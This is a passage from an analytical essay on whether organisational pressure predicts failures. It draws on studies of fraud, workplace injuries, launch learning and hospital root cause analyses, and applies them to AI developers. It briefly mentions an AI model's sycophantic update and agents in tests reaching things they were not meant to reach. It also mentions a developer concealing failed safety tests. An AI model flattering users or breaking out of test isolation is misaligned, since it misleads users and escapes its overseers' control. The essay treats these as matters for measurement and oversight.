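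Out of sample, over 80% of the companies in the highest-risk group were later accused of fraud, compared with under 2.5% in the lowest-risk group. Managers tended to be paid less than expected before a fraud, which fits fear of dismissal better than greed. This is the strongest result here for an organisation-level explanation.

Its precision would be much lower in the real market, however. The sample had 91 accused companies and 372 others, or about four honest companies for each accused one. If 1% of companies in the market were fraudulent, there would be 99 honest companies for each fraudulent one, about 24 times as many as in the sample. A group with four frauds per false alarm in the sample would then have four frauds per 24 false alarms in the market. Counting each company once, the precision would fall from 80% to about 14%. This would still be a lift of 14, and it is worth testing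 on recent companies.

*Prevention is Better than Cure* starts from another idea about pressure, the "slippery slope". Managers who must keep meeting profit forecasts make small, legal adjustments at first, then larger ones, until they break the rules. This resembles the gradual acceptance of damaged seals that Vaughan described at NASA. The paper's model is designed to detect this slope from the digits in quarterly accounts. Under Benford's law, 1 is the first digit of about 30% of naturally occurring numbers, and 9 is the first digit of about 5%. Human adjustments disturb this pattern, so a growing departure from it may mean that managers are adjusting the accounts more.

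On companies held back from its construction, the model flagged 91% of misreporting companies one year ahead, 84% two years ahead and 74% three or more years ahead, along with 30% of the companies that did not misreport. Its precision was 36%, far higher than the F-score's, but the reported figures imply that about 16% of the held-back sample misreported, under a definition that includes restatements and lawsuits. The lift is therefore about 2.3, and the maximum for a model that flags 40% of the sample is 2.5.

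That is close to the maximum, but the forecasts are imprecise about timing. In the manuscript's main example, the model flagged HP at the end of 2010 for misreporting that began in 2015. A warning that stays in place for four years has many chances to come true, and a board might well start to ignore it. The model also measures adjustments to the accounts, not the pressure on managers. They may adjust more because of a demanding target or for some other reason.

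More recent work uses more detailed data. In *Predicting Material Misstatements Using Machine Learning*, Parker, Jiang and colleagues combined raw accounting items with information about audits and qualitative features, and their model predicted misstatements one and two years ahead better than earlier models did. Useful predictors included comprehensive income, whether the company is foreign, and interest and penalties on disputed tax benefits. Disputed taxes might reflect aggressive management, but none of these predictors directly measures what managers stand to gain or lose, so the model's success is no evidence for or against the idea that pressure predicts fraud.

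### How far the comparison with AI holds

The fraud results could overstate or understate how well deployment pressure predicts AI failures, because fraud is deliberate and most AI failures are not. Most people under pressure never commit fraud, so any rule that predicts fraud from pressure has low precision. A manager who cuts a week of testing doesn't have to be willing to lie, so haste might lead to AI failures more often than pressure leads to fraud. But a rushed system fails only if it also has a fault that the missing tests would have found.

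Pressure also varies less among AI developers than among listed companies. The fraud studies could compare chief executives with very different stakes in the share price, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and they compete for much the same customers and investors. Suppose that heavy pressure triples the chance of a failure. If a fifth of launches are under heavy pressure, flagging them gives a lift of 2.1. If 90% are, the lift is only 1.07, even though pressure is just as harmful. Comparing more and less rushed launches within one company should work better than comparing companies.

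The F-score has no AI equivalent yet. Its seven inputs exist for nearly every listed company because the law requires standard accounts, and Dechow and colleagues estimated its weights using 494 misstated records. AI developers publish no comparable records, and a dozen well-investigated incidents would be far too few to estimate seven weights.

The experience of auditors carries over more easily, because it concerns people using lists of risk factors. Lou and Wang cite one study in which auditors with a checklist assessed fraud risk no better than auditors without one, while auditors with a statistical model did better than both groups. In another study they cite, a checklist made auditors' diagnoses less effective. An AI company should not assume that giving its safety staff a list of warning signs, such as "schedule pressure", will help. It could instead record the same few facts about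 every launch and use the results to work out how much weight each one deserves.

Concealing a known risk is the closest parallel to fraud. If a developer tells a regulator that its model passed a test its staff know it failed, someone has deliberately made a false statement. The incentives are similar too, since the truth could delay a launch or frighten investors. The finding that pressure matters more where monitoring is weak seems likely to apply here.

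Concealment is also easier to score than a careless decision, because an inspector can compare what a company said with what its staff knew that day. Cruise's early crash reports would have failed that comparison, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A regulator could check a random sample of every developer's safety reports this way and see whether omissions were more common shortly before a launch or a funding round.

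## Pressure, learning and later accidents in other industries

Many US employers must log injuries at each factory, warehouse or shop every year, so researchers can compare the same workplace when its owner was under more pressure and when it was under less. Nobody outside an AI company can yet make that comparison for launches. Injuries are also more like AI failures than fraud is, because people rarely intend them. But the most common injuries are sprains, bruises and cuts, and their causes may differ from those of rare disasters.

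Most of this research tests organisation-level explanations. Some of it is relevant to industry-level explanations, but very little compares either kind with explanations based on the state of the equipment.

### Companies that just meet their profit forecasts

Investors punish companies that miss analysts' profit forecasts even slightly. eBay's share price once fell 22% after the company missed by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017, *Earnings expectations and employee safety*) studied companies that met the forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share, because earlier research had shown that these companies manage their reported profits more often than companies that beat the forecast easily. They linked company results to more than 35,000 yearly injury records from workplaces at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences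 of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts than at the rest. At those companies, injuries were more common where output per employee was higher and where spending that managers could easily cut had fallen. This fits the idea that people were working faster or longer, with less training and supervision. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers had to infer it from broader spending.

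Knowing this would help an inspector little. A rate 12% above everyone else's gives a lift below 1.12. If a fifth of all workplaces belonged to such companies, the lift would be about 1.09, so visiting only those workplaces would turn up about 109 injuries for every 100 at similar workplaces picked at random. The inspector also couldn't use the rule in time, since nobody knows which companies have just met their forecasts until they publish their profits. If the pressure causes the whole difference, removing it would prevent about 11% of the injuries at these companies, or about 2% of all injuries.

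A company that missed its forecast by a cent was probably under just as much pressure, but it is in the comparison group. The study therefore picks out companies that may have done something to hit the target, much as an open objection on launch day picks out companies that acted on a deadline. Having a demanding target, whether or not anyone cuts corners to meet it, could have a smaller effect.

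The link Caskey and Ozel found between barely meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies with a lot of government contracts. Unions enforce safety rules, and the other two conditions make injuries more expensive for the company. This resembles the finding in China that incentives matter more for fraud where monitoring is weak. But when injuries are expensive, a company also has a reason not to record them. A US government audit suggested that employees leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. Underreporting is a less likely explanation for the union result, because unions usually make it safer to complain.

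Researchers have since used Caskey and Ozel's approach to study other kinds of harm. According to UCLA Anderson Review, companies that just met their forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to commit wage theft, such as refusing overtime pay. Another study found that releases of toxic substances were 15% higher when a company was close to its forecast than when it was far above or below it. These effects are small, but together they are the best evidence here that an organisation-level condition can predict several classes of failure, including some, such as wage theft, that a component-level lesson about a worn cable would not cover.

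The stock market's effects on safety appear to be mixed. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, and the link was stronger at companies with weak internal governance. Analysts monitor companies as well as writing forecasts, and managers talk about safety more often on calls with investors when more analysts are listening. Visits from head office may also have mixed effects. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which workplaces that were easy to reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations, but the pattern reversed when managers were struggling to meet a forecast.

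### Too little money and too much work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examined a different kind of pressure, a shortage of money. It used 43,721 yearly records from workplaces owned by 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. Some workplaces appeared more than once, so each of these could be compared with itself in different years. When the owner's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical amount of variation between companies, the injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5% higher.

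A company's injury rate was unrelated to its debt in later years, so injuries probably weren't driving it into debt. But when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, they found no link between injuries and how much cash the company held or brought in. If a lack of money causes injuries, we would expect those measures to matter too.

Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that gave some companies more cash, or less, for reasons unrelated to safety:

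- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that time.
- During the 2000s the oil price rose and fell, changing how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

They matched workplaces affected by each event with similar unaffected ones. Injuries fell when companies got more cash and rose when they got less. The estimated effect of a typical change in cash flow ranged from 8.4% to 11.9%.

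No single comparison is convincing. Injury trends in the two credit crisis groups already differed before the crisis, and the oil comparison included only 150 affected workplaces from 19 companies. When the researchers matched workplaces within the same industry, the effect of the tax change was no longer statistically significant in one of their two types of model. Still, to explain all the results, a hidden bias would have to skew them toward the same conclusion in three unrelated events. Earlier findings are mixed. Cohn and Wardlaw cite two studies linking serious airline accidents to low operating margins, and one in which companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. They note that the last study was small, and that a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule.

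More recent work supports the idea that orders to cut costs are part of the explanation. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more say over how it spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety for ordinary employees got worse after lenders stepped in. Private equity buyouts are harder to explain this way. They usually add a lot of debt, but UCLA Anderson Review reports that safety improved in the two years after them. Perhaps no longer having to meet quarterly forecasts helped more than the debt hurt. The new owners may also have wanted a clean safety record before selling the company again.

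Mining data can help separate the effects of a shortage of money from those of pressure to produce. When the price of its metal rises, a mine earns more and can afford better equipment, but each hour of lost production also costs it more. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that price rises substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules at US metal mines. Shocks that only gave a mine more cash reduced its injuries.

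This matters for AI because the leading developers have raised enormous amounts of money while racing to release their models. From Cohn and Wardlaw alone, we might expect rich companies to be safer, but the mining study suggests that they may not be if each week of delay also costs them more. Investigators who blame "commercial pressure" therefore need to specify whether they mean a shortage of money or the cost of delay, since the two can lead to opposite predictions about the same company.

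Charles and colleagues also come closer than most to testing an industry-level cause. World metal prices affect many mines at once and change often, so researchers can compare periods of low and high pressure. Competition between AI developers may also vary from month to month. A company could compare how often agents reached something they were not supposed to in tests run just after a rival's release and in tests run during quieter periods.

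In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, injury rates varied more within industries than between them, although the industry categories were broad. Much of the variation within industries must be luck, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for drawing lessons about particular companies or workplaces rather than whole industries. Half the workplaces had fewer than 100 employees. A workplace with 50 employees and the average injury rate would have about two injuries a year, but by chance it would sometimes have none and sometimes four. Anyone who ranks AI companies by their number of serious incidents in a single year will face a similar problem.

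### Whether safety climate predicts injuries

Safety climate is workers' shared view of how much safety matters where they work. Researchers measure it by surveying workers, for example on whether managers take safety seriously, and averaging the answers for each team or site. These surveys directly measure something that investigators often infer when they blame an accident on an organisation's culture.

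*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined earlier studies of factors associated with accidents and injuries. It reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. A negative correlation means that workers with more of a factor tended to have fewer accidents.

| Workers' view of | Correlation with accidents, individuals | Correlation with accidents, groups |
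|---|---|---|
| Safety climate overall | −0.14 | −0.39 |
| Management's commitment to safety | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Safety systems | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Work pressure | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| How risky the job is | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents. The link was stronger in studies that took accidents from medical or official records (−0.42) than in studies that asked workers about them (−0.21). This is reassuring because a worker in a bad mood might complain about both managers and injuries on the same questionnaire, which would create a link only in the studies that asked workers.

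Work pressure looks almost irrelevant for individuals. It looks important for groups, but the group figure of 0.33 is weak evidence because it comes from three studies of 103 groups in all, while the figure for individuals comes from 15 studies of more than 21,000 people. The paper's table also gives the group figure a negative sign before correction for measurement error and a positive one afterwards, apparently a misprint.

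Most of the studies in this meta-analysis can't show whether the safety climate or the injuries came first. A team that has just seen a colleague lose a finger will probably rate its managers' commitment to safety lower than it did the week before. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore divided the research into studies that surveyed workers before counting injuries and studies in which the injuries came before the survey. The second design can just as well show that injuries affect climate, though many researchers had treated both as tests of whether climate affects injuries.

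For groups, the correlation was −0.24 when the survey came first and −0.29 when the injuries did. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small and conclude that climate and injuries probably influence each other. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found a stronger correlation when the survey came first (−0.33) than when the injuries did (−0.22), but it mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups. The new comparison has only 11 results in one set and 10 in the other, too few to establish which effect is larger. It does show that climate has some value for predicting future injuries.

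We can convert the −0.24 correlation into a rough lift. Suppose climate scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, and an inspector flags the fifth of groups with the worst climate. About 30% of those groups would be in the worst fifth for injuries, compared with 20% of all groups, for a lift of 1.5 out of a possible 5. Real injury counts are lumpier than a bell curve, so the true lift could differ somewhat. The estimate is still higher than the 1.09 for companies that just met their forecasts, and the inspector could use climate scores in advance.

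The surveys went out of date. The longer researchers counted injuries, the weaker the link with safety climate became, and the length of the count explained 39% of the differences between results. New managers, new machines or a merger can change a workplace after a survey. If the same holds for AI companies, an assessment of a developer's culture may be of little use in judging a model that the developer tests a year later.

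Severe injuries were also harder to predict. Only two of the 11 results covered only injuries that needed more than basic first aid, and their average correlation was −0.08. Those two studies included just 50 groups, so the weak result may be due to chance. Still, this evidence gives little support for using a culture survey to predict rare and serious failures.

Management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries more consistently (−0.30) than any other part of safety climate that Beus and colleagues could examine separately. Groups that rated their safety procedures and communication highly had slightly more injuries afterwards, but this result came from four small studies and could easily be due to chance. A broad finding that a company has a "poor safety culture" may therefore be less useful than a narrow one about what its managers do when safety costs money.

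The timing test doesn't account for a workplace's past injury record. Dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that about 65% of a company's departure from the average injury rate carries over into the next year. Workers who have seen many accidents will report a bad climate, and more accidents will follow because the machines are still dangerous, even if the climate has no effect of its own. To show that a climate survey improves on predictions from the injury record alone, researchers would have to compare groups with the same record but different climates. Before paying for a culture survey, an AI developer could do a simple version of this check by seeing how well last year's near misses predict this year's.

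A good safety record may also carry over to a new kind of hazard. US workplaces with lower injury rates before 2020 recorded lower rates of COVID-19 infection in 2020. Repairing a particular machine would not have protected workers from the virus, so something more general about those workplaces seems to have helped. However, part of the correlation could come from underreporting, if employers that hid injuries also hid infections.

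### Hazardous work against bad management

The table above contains one of the few comparisons between an organisational predictor of accidents, safety climate, and a roughly technical one, perceived risk. How risky workers consider their job depends partly on the equipment and materials they use. Safety climate had the stronger link with accidents for groups (−0.39 against 0.13), but perceived risk had a slightly stronger link for individuals (0.18 against −0.14). Whether technology or management appears to matter more therefore depends on whether the researchers averaged the surveys by group.

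Averaging can strengthen a link without making the cause more important. One worker's opinion reflects their temperament and what happened that morning, but most of this cancels out when a team's opinions are averaged. Injuries are also rare for any one person but fairly common in a group, which makes patterns easier to detect. Averaging should have strengthened the link for risk in the same way. It didn't, but only three studies of 118 groups tested this.

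A bigger problem is that some safety climate surveys also ask how dangerous the job is. Beus and colleagues argue that the danger built into a job is not part of safety climate, since firefighting is dangerous even in a well-run fire service. Yet half of the climate surveys that they judged to contain irrelevant questions asked about this danger. In studies that measured injuries before climate, these questions were more strongly linked to injuries than overall climate was. Some of the effect that researchers have attributed to management may therefore come from the equipment.

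The studies may also understate technical causes, because many cover a single factory or trade. When every team uses the same machines, the machines can't be the reason one team has more injuries than another.

A fair comparison would measure each separately. Researchers could survey the staff at several hundred sites in different industries, while engineers who hadn't seen the answers rated the machinery. They would then count injuries over the next year and check how well the survey and the machinery ratings each predicted them, both alone and combined with the site's past record. In an AI version, one team would inspect how well each test is isolated, and another would record which launches went ahead despite an objection.

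### What airlines and rocket makers learn from failure

Studies of learning compare how well organisations do after a failure. *Learning From Complexity* (Haunschild and Ni, 2000) sets out two theories about how airlines learn from accidents. An airline might learn more from a run of similar accidents, because the problem becomes impossible to ignore, or from a mixture of accidents, because people can compare them and see what they have in common.

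In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They measured learning by how far an airline's accident rate fell, after controlling for other things that affect it. Airlines whose earlier errors had varied causes generally had fewer accidents later. They think that variety leads to a deeper search for causes, while similar errors make it easier to settle on a simple explanation, such as blaming the pilot.

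This indirectly supports general lessons. An airline that has had an engine problem, a loading mistake and a missed inspection can't explain all three with one part, so it has to look for a wider cause. But the finding concerns the accidents an airline had, not how general its written lessons were. Another explanation is that an airline that keeps having the same accident may not have repaired the fault. It would then do better to act on its component-level lesson than to look for a more general one. Checking whether the later accidents repeated the old cause would help to separate these explanations.

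If the researchers are right, an AI company should study different kinds of failure together, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update and the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone who read only about the break-in could easily conclude that the main problem was the package service rather than the behaviour that training had rewarded.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets and satellites into orbit. This industry is well suited to comparing failure with success because failed launches are hard to hide and successful ones are also recorded. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) summarises their results. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from success faded faster. The size of the failure also mattered, as organisations that failed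 spectacularly often did better in the long run.

Some improvement after a spectacular failure would happen even without learning, because a launch company with an ordinary rocket and very bad luck will probably have better luck next time. Companies that closed after a failure also have no later launches to count. Still, the result fits NASA's history, in which each successful flight with damaged seals made the next one seem safer. It also suggests that a company might learn little from a near miss that it records as a success.

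Both studies concern whether organisations learn at all. They can't show whether a rocket maker improved because it replaced a valve, checked all similar valves or changed who could stop a launch. To find out, someone would have to classify the changes each organisation made after a failure and then follow its later launches. Accident investigators have already published many of the reports needed for this.

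### What hospitals do with their findings

Hospitals provide the closest look at what happens between finding a problem and fixing it. After a patient suffers serious harm, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, in which a team traces the causes and proposes changes. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses from eight years at a large American teaching hospital. Only 106 proposed any solutions. Training was the most common, at 20% of the solutions, closely followed by process changes. Reinforcing an existing policy made up another 15%.

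Several types of event, including leaving an object inside a patient after surgery, kept happening even though teams had analysed them repeatedly. The study had no comparison hospital, so we can't tell how many more events there would have been without the analyses, and the recurrences don't prove a failure to learn. The categories are also broad. A sponge left behind after a miscount and a broken piece of catheter fall under the same heading, so a remedy for the first may have worked even though events in that category continued.

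*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded the 1,137 recommendations in all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious events in public hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria between 2010 and 2015. It used a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs that rates actions as strong, medium or weak. Strong actions, such as installing connectors that fit only the right tube, change the equipment or the building to make a mistake difficult or impossible. Medium actions include checklists, software improvements and extra staff. Weak actions, such as training, warnings and new policies, depend on people remembering to behave differently.

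Only 8% of the recommendations were strong, while 44% were medium and 48% were weak. Although the analyses averaged five recommendations each, 72% of them included no strong one. Strong actions usually cost more, and a team with a few weeks and no budget can write a policy much more easily than it can replace the hospital's pumps.

The grades are based on engineers' judgement about what tends to work. Neither study followed hospitals to see whether they carried out the recommendations, or whether harm fell further after strong ones than after weak ones. A connector that can't fit the wrong tube plausibly prevents more errors than a poster does, but the size of the difference is unknown. A strong action can also be narrow. For example, the new connector won't prevent wrong doses.

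Neither study compared the strength of recommendations across levels, so they don't show that general lessons are to blame for all this training and reminding. A general finding such as "communication was poor" does lead naturally to a course on communication, but specific findings can produce weak remedies too. In the mattress case, the retailer could respond to the component-level lesson by reminding its programmer to delete withdrawn pages. It could respond to the organisation-level lesson with launch software that stays locked until the tester closes her objection. The hospital scale would rate the reminder as weak and the lock as strong, although the lock comes from the more general lesson.
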